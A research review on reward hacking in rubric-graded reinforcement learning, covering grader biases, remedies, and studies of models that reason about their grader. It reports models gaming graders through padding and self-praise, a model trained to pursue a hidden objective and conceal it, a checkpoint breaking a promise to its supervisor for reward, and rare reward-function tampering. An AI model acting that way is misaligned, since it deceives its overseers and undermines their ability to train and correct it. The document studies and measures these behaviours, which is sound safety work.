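A reference panel of frontier models is expensive to run throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the model being trained. They put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write ten answers to each prompt. They then calculate how probable the model finds each answer when the rubric is hidden and when it is visible:

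gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the model gives the tokens a typical probability of 0.40 without the rubric and 0.50 with it, the gap is ln 0.40 − ln 0.50, or about −0.22. If the probability without the rubric rises to 0.45, the gap shrinks to about −0.11. A gap near zero means the model answers much as it would if it could see the rubric.

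When the original model could see the medical rubrics, the panel gave it 0.75, about twice the highest score that the model trained with the weak grader reached without seeing them. The original model could therefore already meet most of the criteria, but it couldn't guess which of many possible facts, disclaimers and formats a rubric would require.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's. The weak grader's score did not help in deciding when to stop because it kept rising to the end, or nearly to the end. In the medical runs with the weak grader, across the three model sizes, the checkpoint at the training score's peak was 0.45 to 1.81 points out of 100 below the panel's best checkpoint, while the one at the gap's best point was at most 0.13 below.

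The gap measures only how much of the rubric the model has learned, so it can't show that the rubric is incomplete. With the strong grader, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, and a developer relying on it would have continued. By then, the judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

### Remedies

Using a stronger grader is the simplest remedy and has the clearest evidence behind it. The main objection has been cost, since a developer has to grade every training answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer small models such as GPT-5-mini agree with the panel on about 90% of criteria, so developers can probably avoid most of the damage without paying for a frontier grader. The remedy is less clear when the model in training is itself one of the most capable. GPT-OSS-120B was grading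 a much smaller model, and a developer training its best model may not have a stronger one to use as a grader.

Penalties for faults address the incomplete rubrics more directly. RIFL, for example, adds fixed criteria against known tricks, such as self-praise meant to fool the grader. But a penalty has to be large to discourage padding. Suppose an extra claim has a 10% chance of meeting a criterion worth 5 points and a 5% chance of being false. Adding it earns half a point on average before any penalty, so it lowers the expected score only if the penalty for a false claim is more than 10 points.

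A single criterion such as "contains no incorrect statements" doesn't penalize each false claim, because an answer can fail it only once. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being false, an answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance of containing an error, and errors after the first don't lower the score further. To penalize every error, a grader would have to count the false claims.

Developers can also revise the rubric during training. Some methods compare pairs of the model's current answers to find qualities that the rubric doesn't mention, then add criteria for them. This could catch a habit, such as padding, that the model picks up during training and that the original rubric doesn't cover. But scores from different stages of training are then no longer comparable, so the developer needs a fixed test to see whether the model is improving.

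*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the full rubric but, at each training step, drops a random share of a prompt's criteria, typically 30% to 50%, and scores all the answers to that prompt on the rest. On average, this scales down every answer's lead over the others equally, but leads that depend on few criteria become much noisier. Suppose answer A is 4 points ahead because of a single criterion, while answer B is 4 points ahead because of four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both have an average lead of 2 points. But A's lead is always either 4 or 0, while B's is between 1 and 3 points 87.5% of the time. A trick that satisfies one valuable criterion therefore gets a less consistent reward than a generally better answer. The researchers present this as the intuition behind the method, not a proven explanation.

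The experiments trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the results on separate benchmarks. Dropping criteria barely changed the best score each model reached but slowed the decline afterwards. In science, the 8-billion-parameter model fell 21.5 points from its peak with no criteria dropped and 16.4 points with half of them dropped. Averaged over the late part of training, the best improvements were 7 points in science and 3 in medicine. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave worse results than dropping none, and so did giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most.

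The medical improvement may be due to chance. It comes from the 4-billion-parameter model, the only case in which Yang and colleagues ran the same dropout setting twice. The two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The science results look more reliable because the improvement is larger and appears at all three model sizes. Dropout only selects from criteria already in the rubric, so it can't add missing ones.

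*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to find the criteria missing from a rubric before training begins. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but is still bad. For a question about the capital of France, the answer might name Paris and then place it in Asia. If a second model confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric to catch it, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. The rubrics improved much less when the first model only described possible defects instead of writing a full answer.

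The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. Training three small models on the repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. The lead held after correcting for length and formatting, which suggests that the models weren't just padding their answers. But this is only indirect evidence about reward hacking, because the tests compare finished models and don't show whether the training score and true quality diverged. Any mistake by the model that confirms defects also ends up in the rubric.

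*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to test such rubrics, using 169 tasks that call for a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. One task is to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents contain no trials on preventing infection and no such number. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave "0.0%" full marks for prevention, as if the lack of trials meant the drug had no effect. An answer that claimed 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that explained why the evidence gave no number scored 36.

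The researchers had eleven models write rubrics for 150 of these tasks. Depending on the model, between 8% and 26% of the rubrics gave a dishonest answer at least as many points as the honest one. A general instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly. On 45 particularly hard tasks, it reduced the share of such rubrics from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5.

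These rates come from a strong model that read the rubric and tried to beat it. A model in training never sees the rubric and has to find weaknesses by trial and error, so it might exploit fewer of them. The rates also depend heavily on which model decides whether an answer is dishonest. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, Qin and colleagues got a rate of 33% when Claude Opus 5 made that decision, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that uses only one model for this check could miss more than half of the weaknesses that another model would report.

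## Planted and natural biases in model graders

To show that a grader's bias made a model worse, researchers need to know what the bias is and compare training with and without it. Wang and colleagues did this by planting the bias themselves in a test environment called CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL). They treat a grade as the sum of quality, bias and noise.

### A grader with a known fault

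CHERRL uses two graders, both running Qwen3.5-27B. The first scores each answer against its rubric, from 0 to 1. The second only checks whether the answer has one particular feature. The model trains on

reward = rubric score + 0.5 · b

where b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. An answer that deserves 0.4 gets 0.9 if it has the feature, and so beats an answer that deserves 0.8 and lacks it.

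The researchers planted four biases, one at a time:

- **Lexical:** certain words or phrases, such as "empower" or a closing "feel free".
- **Tone:** blessings and reassuring closing remarks.
- **Self-praise:** claims that the answer itself is good.
- **Format:** a fixed layout, such as exactly three sections.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks. The rubric score is a proxy for true quality. It doesn't have the planted bias but may have others. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the rubric grader's by 0.095 on average.

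The researchers define the start of exploitation as the first step at which the average reward exceeds the average rubric score by about 0.1 and the feature appears in at least 15% to 30% of the highest-scoring answers. A gap of 0.1 means that about a fifth of all answers are getting the bonus. The researchers tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. The definition doesn't require the rubric score to fall, so it marks when the model begins using the feature regularly, which may be before any loss of quality.

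In the table below, models trained on VerInstruct are tested on IFBench, another instruction-following benchmark, and the others are tested on HealthBench. The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature is associated with good answers early in training.

| Training data | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Exploited from step | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
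| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

Without a planted bias, training raised the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. All six biased runs scored lower, and four ended below the model's score before training. Self-praise took the longest to appear and lowered scores the most on both datasets.

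Testing with a different model grader might not have revealed the problem. On Arena-Hard, a test in which a model compares pairs of answers, the trained model scored 10.5 after training on VerInstruct with the self-praise bonus and 8.5 after clean training. The difference is small, but Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's grader rewards some of the same habits.

### Finding a bias and exploiting it

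Wang and colleagues separate how soon a model discovers a bias from how fast it exploits the bias afterwards. They link discovery to the odds ratio, which they calculate from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful answers / odds of the feature in the rest

An answer counts as successful if its rubric score is above 0.5. If 20% of successful answers and 32% of the others contain self-praise, the odds of self-praise are 0.25 and 0.47, and the odds ratio is 0.53. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers. Training then reinforces it along with whatever made those answers successful, even before the bonus has much effect. When the ratio is well below 1, answers with the feature tend to have lower rubric scores, which counteracts the bonus.

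On each dataset, the three biases appeared in order of their odds ratios, from highest to lowest. With only three biases per dataset, this would happen on both by chance one time in 36. The ratio doesn't predict the timing across datasets, since the lexical bias had a higher ratio on VerInstruct but appeared earlier on HealthBench. On HealthBench, the model also began to exploit the lexical bias earlier when the bonus was larger, at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

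A bias usually spread quickly once the model had found it. In the HealthBench lexical run, it went from 20% of outputs to 60% in 18 steps. The exception was the format bias on VerInstruct, which took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, and a larger bonus didn't speed it up. Wang and colleagues attribute the slow spread to Qwen3-4B's difficulty producing the layout. When they asked the model directly for each feature, it succeeded 100% of the time for the lexical bias, 98.7% for tone, 95% for self-praise and 66% for format. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a single difficult feature that spread slowly. The researchers also smoothed the format figures over time, which would make any rise look more gradual.

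In two runs, one with the tone bias on VerInstruct and one with the format bias on HealthBench, the model never exploited the bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that it seldom earned the bonus because reassuring closings are rare in instruction-following tasks and rigid layouts are rare in medical answers. Egashira and colleagues had similarly found that their "python" fault had no effect on a model that never wrote the word. Wang and colleagues expect that the model would eventually have discovered both biases with longer training, but they didn't test this.

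A planted bonus of 0.5 is also very large, at half the range of the rubric score. Ordinary graders usually have several smaller biases at once.

### The order of the answers

A grader that compares two answers may favour one because of its position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite earlier studies in which swapping the order of the answers changed between 25% and 50% of verdicts. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 graders in March and April 2026. For the 16 graders they tested for consistency, swapping typically changed 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench, where experts had chosen the answer they preferred, and 17% on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

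The bias has therefore shrunk but not disappeared, and it varies a lot between models. A grader with no order bias would pick the first answer half the time if it judged every pair in both orders. The table shows the distance from 50% on MT-Bench.

| Grader | Order bias (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 |
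| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 |

Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4, so those graders might do better in normal use.

An overall order bias near zero can also hide bias on individual questions, since a grader that favours the first answer on half the questions and the second on the other half has no bias on average. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first answer on 17 of 29 questions and the second answer or a tie on the other 12, which could easily be chance. But order had a significant effect on 24 of the 29 questions taken individually.

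The direction of the bias also varies between tasks. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of those 29 questions, but when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it mostly favoured the second. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench, yet of the 908 pairs of summaries where order affected its verdict, it chose whichever came second 794 times and whichever came first just once. A developer therefore can't measure a grader's order bias on one task and subtract it from the results on another.

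The standard remedy for position bias is to grade each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Suppose answer A is better by 0.2, and the grader adds 0.5 to whichever answer it sees first. A leads by 0.7 when it comes first, and B leads by 0.3 when B comes first. The verdicts conflict, so the developer records a tie and loses the information that A is better. If the grader returns scores, the developer can instead average A's two leads, 0.7 and −0.3, which gives the correct 0.2. The average is exact only if the bonus for coming first is the same in both orders.

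Grading each pair in both orders doubles the number of grading calls, and counting changed verdicts as ties can discard a lot of data. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 38% of pairs when the order was swapped. Swapping is still a good remedy for pure order bias, and developers have little excuse for not using it.

Grading one answer at a time avoids bias from the order of the answers, but the options on the grading scale still have an order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests whether that order affects grades by rotating the options so that each score appears equally often in each position.

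### Length

Length was one of the first biases researchers noticed in model graders. Norman and colleagues report that studies from around 2023 attributed 20% to 40% of the variation in verdicts to length and style. In their own tests, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 graders. A correlation of 0.011 explains about 0.01% of the variation.

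They conclude that length bias has fallen substantially over the past two generations of models. That may be right, but the oldest graders in their study, from spring 2024, also had correlations below 0.01. They didn't test any models from 2023 with the same method, so some of the apparent improvement may come from how they measured it. They also used a single set of grading instructions and warn against assuming the result holds for others.

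Training can produce long answers even when the correlation is low. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model nearly tripled the length of its answers because the rubrics rewarded extra content.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling the grader to penalise unnecessary length, or cutting every answer to a fixed length before grading, though cutting can remove an answer's conclusion. Developers can also subtract points for length, but it is hard to know how many. Suppose an extra 100 words raises the average grade by 0.09, of which 0.04 comes from useful content and 0.05 from bias. If the developer subtracts the full 0.09, 100 words of padding lower the grade by 0.04, but 100 useful words no longer raise it. The right deduction is 0.05, but the developer needs a separate measure of quality, such as a reference panel, to work that out.

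### A grader's own answers

Researchers have long suspected that model graders favour their own answers, which could reflect bias or, for strong models, better answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers and found that much of the preference was deserved. Undeserved preference was most common on tasks that the grader itself did badly.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked for it in rubric grading. They used criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer avoids commas or whether code passes a certain test, and counted how often a grader passed an answer that had failed. Their main measure is

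self-preference ratio = share of its own failures it passes / share of unrelated models' failures it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On coding problems, eight of the twelve graders had a ratio clearly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8, and GPT-5's was about 20, even though 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most ratios were just above 1, and only two were statistically significant.

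With HealthBench's criteria, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of five models did. That gap is larger than GPT-6 Astra's 2.5-point lead over Claude Fable 5 on HealthBench Professional, but the two tests differ, so the 4-point figure can't be applied directly to that lead. Llama 4 Maverick, by contrast, was harsher on its own answers, with a ratio of 0.71.

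Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most of what earlier studies measured was uncertainty. A model that gets a question wrong will probably also struggle to judge answers to it, and may vote for its own wrong answer more or less at random. They therefore replaced the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Self-preference is then

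chance of voting for its own wrong answer − chance of voting for the other model's wrong answer

On a set of open-ended questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own worse answers a 39.1% chance of winning, but only 6.8 points of that remained after the correction. Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies and found that uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured effect, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

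The correction may also explain part of GPT-5's ratio of 20. The same misunderstanding that makes GPT-5 fail a coding test could lead it to mark its own code as correct. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, but the ratio doesn't include that control. Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested older models, such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o, so their percentages may not apply to GPT-5.

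Whether the cause is self-preference or uncertainty matters less for training. A grader and the model it trains probably make some of the same mistakes if they come from the same family. The grader will then reward those mistakes, even if it doesn't favor its own outputs.

Having the grader reason before it answers is a weaker remedy than it first seemed. The 2025 study found that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of this effect after correcting for uncertainty, and Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning didn't help on simple instructions.

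Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five graders from different families reduced self-preference, though it didn't remove it completely, and was at least as accurate as the individual graders. Most of the benefit came from including good graders, and less from mixing families. A panel should help more with biases that its graders don't share. If one of five graders adds 0.3 to its own family's answers, the panel's average score is only 0.06 too high, but if all five add 0.3 for a confident tone, the average is still 0.3 too high.

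A developer could also reserve one family of models for grading and never test or train that family. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests this but warns that models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so the bias may remain.

### When the grader can see names

Graders can also favour a model because they can see its name. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coding agents, which open files and run programs on their own. Each agent had to pick the best of four answers to each of ten questions in a spreadsheet. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but the spreadsheet attributed them to Claude Opus 3, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The researchers shuffled the names for every question, so an unbiased grader would choose each name about 25% of the time.

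Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, Codex running GPT-5.4, and an agent based on Qwen3.6-Max each graded 2,500 everyday questions and 2,500 mathematical proofs. All three favoured answers with the names of the larger models, Claude Opus 3 and GPT-4o. On the proofs, Claude Code chose "Claude Opus 3" 37% of the time and "GPT-4o" 26%. With 2,500 questions, chance would normally move a result by only a percentage point or two.

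Claude Code also favoured Anthropic's name over OpenAI's within each model size. Codex favoured "GPT-4o" over "Claude Opus 3" on the everyday questions but chose the two equally often on the proofs. The Qwen agent, which comes from neither company, favoured Anthropic's names.

To check whether the agents thought their own company's models were better, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 to rate how well each named model would do. For everyday questions, Claude rated GPT-4o above Claude Opus 3 but more often chose answers labelled Claude Opus 3. GPT-5.4 rated Claude Opus 3 higher but more often chose answers labelled GPT-4o. Company loyalty is therefore a reasonable explanation for Claude, which also favoured Anthropic in the paper's other tests. It is less convincing for GPT-5.4, which favoured OpenAI only in this test.

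Another model read the agents' commentary from all 1,500 runs and found no mention of possible bias and no sign that an agent had used the names. The researchers didn't check the agents' private reasoning or the commands they ran, so the names may have come up there.

On the everyday questions, hiding the names by telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed the bias in both Claude Code and Codex. Telling them to load only the columns needed for a fair assessment removed it only in Claude Code. Deleting the column of names before grading would be safer, because it doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction. But a grader may still recognise its own style. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference is related to how well a grader can identify its own answers.

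### Why agreement with people isn't enough

Developers often justify a model grader by how often it agrees with people. On MT-Bench, the best graders that Norman and colleagues tested agreed with human experts about 85% of the time. The researchers say this overstates the graders' ability, because some agreement happens by chance, and they prefer Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

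The reported kappa is about 0.48 for a grader with 85% agreement, probably because the 85% leaves out pairs that the experts called ties, whereas kappa includes them. Correcting for chance can't explain a gap that large. There are three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie), so if chance agreement is about a third, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78, and a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement.

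Agreement also depends on the kind of question. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 graders on MT-Bench but near the bottom on JudgeBench. Giving the same verdict every time doesn't guarantee quality. Qwen 3 8B had the highest score for repeating its own verdicts, 0.992 out of 1, but also the largest order bias.

A grader that agrees with people almost all the time can still be unsafe to train against, because developers usually measure agreement on ordinary answers. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain self-praise, and the grader adds 0.5 to the score of each one. About 2% of answer pairs would include exactly one answer with self-praise. Even if the grader got all those pairs wrong, it could still agree with people 98% of the time.

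Training then makes self-praise more common, so the same grader has to judge a different mix of answers. Under the exact solution given earlier, with β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.5 multiplies the odds of self-praise by about 148. If self-praise is otherwise unrelated to the grade, its share rises from 1% of answers to 60%, and pairs with exactly one self-praising answer go from 2% to 48%. With β = 0.05, over 99% of answers would praise themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues' two training graders agreed with medical experts to a similar degree before training, but one later gave far more undeserved credit than the other.

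People therefore need to check high-scoring answers from throughout training, which takes a lot of reading. Wang and colleagues built an agent to do some of it. The agent receives the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, looks for a habit that has become more common, and estimates the step where it began. In five of the six runs where exploitation occurred, its estimate was within 16 steps of the researchers' own. In the gradual format run, it was 82 steps late. Each search cost about $0.05.

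Simpler monitors read the model's reasoning and answers at 16 fixed steps and judged each step separately. They missed the exploitation in three of the six runs, and showing them the rewards didn't help. All six runs contained a planted bias that left visible traces in the text, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm or whether it would notice a subtler habit.

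## Models that reason about their grader

The model in Wang and colleagues' experiments learned to praise itself by trial and error, which required no concept of a grader. Mahmoud and colleagues' models also gained undeserved credit, with no evidence that they intended to. But language models are trained on a lot of text about how developers train language models, and some now mention graders in their reasoning even when nothing in the task refers to one. Such a model could learn from its grades the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and then doing it.

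A model that has learned a habit graders reward and a model that has learned to aim at the grade will behave the same way as long as the graders' tastes don't change. If graders like recipes with chocolate, both models will add chocolate, but only the one that aims at the grade will stop when it learns that graders no longer like it. Researchers can therefore tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. Here, "believes" means only that the model answers and acts as if a claim were true.

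### Turner's two claims

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made two claims about this in 2022, when there was little evidence to go on. The first, written up with Garrett Baker, is an argument against building agents whose goal is a high evaluation. In the design he criticises, an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor looks for the plan with the highest score. His example is a developer who wants diamonds. The argument goes as follows:

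1. The actor aims at the grader's estimate of how many diamonds a plan will produce, and not at diamonds.
2. Any grader that people can build will overrate some plans.
3. The more plans the actor considers, the more likely it is that the top-scoring plan owes its place to an error. This is known as the optimiser's curse.
4. A capable actor can also learn how the grader works and search for its errors directly.
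5. A capable enough actor will therefore find a plan that scores highly without producing diamonds, and nothing in its goal gives it a reason to reject that plan.

Suppose one plan in a million is worthless but gets full marks. An actor that considers 100 random plans has a 0.01% chance of finding one, while an actor that considers ten million is almost certain to find one and will then prefer it to any good plan with a lower score.

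Turner compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. They behave alike while they are young. As the second child gets smarter, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and overrates time spent near the gym, so he works a little less and spends more time there.

The argument depends heavily on whether anyone can build a grader that the actor can't fool. Judging an answer is usually easier than producing one, but Turner says this advantage disappears when the actor knows how the grader works and cares only about the score. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He didn't derive these estimates from any measurement.

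Critics objected that an agent that simply values diamonds must also judge its own plans, and can misjudge them. Turner accepts this, but thinks such an agent would try to avoid errors in its judgment, whereas an agent that aims for a high evaluation would look for them. He also accepts that the curse is mild for someone choosing between three research projects, because the danger comes from searching a very large number of plans.

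Turner's second claim is that models trained by reinforcement learning generally won't come to want reward, such as a high grade, for its own sake. Reward strengthens whatever processing led to the rewarded action. If a developer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the robot's ways of finding and carrying rubbish. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the robot was already having them. Training also selects for everything that reliably goes with reward, such as rubbish in bins, just as strongly as it selects for reward. This answers the common objection that training must produce models that want reward because it selects for high reward. Evolution similarly selected for the spread of genes, but people still use contraception, so selecting for an outcome doesn't always produce a desire for it.

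The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner has since withdrawn an argument that assumed a model wouldn't know what reward was early in training. Language models have already read about reward, so training can strengthen thoughts about it from the start. Turner now considers models that want reward more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce them. He distinguishes wanting reward from finding an unintended way to pass a test, which models often do, for instance by writing the expected answers into their code. When Anthropic tried to lead Claude step by step towards altering its own reward function, Claude did so in well under 1% of trials.

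### A model taught what graders like

Anthropic has deliberately built a model that tailors its answers to its grader. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 biases that reward models might have. Reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even omelette recipes, and to Python code with variable names in a style Python programmers avoid, and lower scores to answers that recommended seeing a doctor. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up articles, memos and transcripts that described these biases as real findings. After this training, the model had learned about the biases but didn't act on them any more than before.

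They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the biases and left the other five out of this stage. For each bias, they measured

exploitation rate = answers that apply the bias / answers where it could apply

The rate rose substantially for the 47 rewarded biases, as expected, but also for the five unrewarded ones. The researchers got similar results when they held out either of two other sets of five. In a version without the made-up documents, the model showed far less of this behaviour, so the spread to unrewarded biases depended on what the model had read about reward models.

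A second test used biases that the model had never encountered. The researchers gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favor blocks of computer code even where they serve no purpose. They then asked about a different article, on solar panels, and the model put part of its answer in a code block. To check whether the model was copying any preference it read about, they also tried articles that attributed such preferences to four other groups, including mathematicians and academic reviewers. After training, the model followed reward models' supposed preferences more than those of the other groups, whereas before training there was almost no difference.

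Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a shorter account of the same study, notes that nothing links the 52 behaviours except the model's knowledge that reward models score them highly. The researchers also found internal features (patterns of activity that they could tie to a topic) that represented reward-model biases and were active while the model wrote a recipe. Switching those features on and off changed whether the model added chocolate, which is good evidence that the model's idea of its grader affected its answers.

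The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary training. The researchers stated each bias explicitly in the documents, then rewarded 47 behaviours that had only the grader's approval in common. These conditions are close to ideal for teaching a model to please its grader. A model in ordinary training would have to infer what its grader rewards from scattered hints, and many of the rewarded behaviours would also be useful to users.

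The model admitted its aim at first, so the researchers trained it not to and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the training data, and all three found the documents about reward models. One of these teams needed only a single researcher working for 90 minutes. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find the cause in more than 70 researcher-hours, although Marks and colleagues believe it could have. Four teams are too few for a firm comparison, but outside evaluators and customers usually have only the access that the fourth team had.

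### Setting the grader against the user

OpenAI's *Measuring reward seeking* (2026) looks for the same tendency in a model that nobody had taught to please graders. It studies several checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run related to OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

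Telling the model in a prompt what its grader rewards isn't a reliable test, because a capable model may recognise the test and respond with whatever it predicts the real evaluator will reward. The late checkpoint did follow the described grader's preference at least once. When a user asked for a random odd number and a block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers, the model answered 4. For their main measurements, the researchers instead trained copies of each checkpoint on made-up papers, news stories and textbooks, much as Marks and colleagues had done.

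A single belief wouldn't have been enough. If a model reads that graders like list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and starts writing more of them, it may have concluded that users like them too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on opposite claims. In one copy's documents, the grader liked list comprehensions and the user preferred ordinary loops. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. The measure is

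gap = share of answers with list comprehensions in the first copy − share in the second

If the first copy uses them in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of about zero, and one that followed the user would have a negative gap. The researchers made the same comparison for every pairing of the grader, the user, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. They also tested two other style choices, the type of quotation marks and how code handles errors.

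Across 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while the gaps between the other parties stayed flat or changed comparatively little. If training had only made the model better at following anything it had read, all the gaps should have grown.

The researchers then studied honesty instead of style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

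| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that honesty earned reward. A developer who tested both only under that belief would conclude that training had made the model more trustworthy. But when the late checkpoint believed the opposite, it broke its promise more than twice as often as the earlier one.

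The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they knew or could predict. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models to cheat on coding tasks. On list comprehensions, the average grader gap was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15, which fits Redwood's view that this model had learned the cheating less thoroughly. The researchers also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the party it was trained to please, and the one trained to please the grader favoured it over the user by 81 points. Results were weaker for the version trained to please users, possibly because the original model already tended to favour the grader.

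The made-up claims may not have been equally believable. A grader could easily prefer list comprehensions, but a company's leadership is unlikely to have a policy on loops, and a model that didn't believe the claim would have less reason to follow it. That could inflate the grader's gap at every checkpoint, and it could explain some of the growth if later checkpoints were better at spotting implausible claims. This objection applies less to the results on honesty, because a company's leaders could plausibly want honesty. The checkpoints also had no safety training, so the numbers don't describe any model that OpenAI has released.

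The method doesn't show why a model follows its grader. The results would look the same whether the model values approval for its own sake, which Turner doubts, or seeks it for some other purpose, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

### Grader awareness inside a model

A model can take account of its grader without mentioning it. Anthropic looked for grader awareness in the internal activity of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (system card, June 2026). The main tool was a natural language autoencoder, which turns that activity into a written description. These descriptions can include things that aren't there, so Anthropic compared them with linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from the same activity. In the training environments where grader awareness was common, the probes responded more strongly on the runs that the descriptions had flagged. A third method, based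 on the kind of internal features used in the hidden-objectives study, found nothing. Anthropic suspects that grader awareness is too complex a concept for the current version of that method.

Anthropic distinguishes passive awareness, where the model believes someone will grade its work, from exploitative awareness, where it appears to act deliberately to satisfy that assumed grader. Most of the awareness it found was passive. Both kinds were concentrated in certain coding environments and considerably more common in environments whose graders were easy to exploit. In those environments, awareness also rose with further training. Anthropic measured this on a somewhat different version of the model from the one it released.

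To find out whether this awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic used steering. A model's activity at any point is a long list of numbers. Researchers average it over prompts that mention some idea and over matching prompts that don't, then take the difference, v. While the model runs, they replace its activity h with

h + s · v

A positive s strengthens the idea and a negative s suppresses it. Suppressing grader awareness reduced three behaviours that Anthropic believes its graders encourage, and it lowered the model's reward. The changes were mostly superficial ones to habits of style and presentation that aren't clearly desirable. If the model had been behaving well mainly because it expected a grade, suppression should have made it behave worse, but Anthropic saw no serious increase in misbehaviour.

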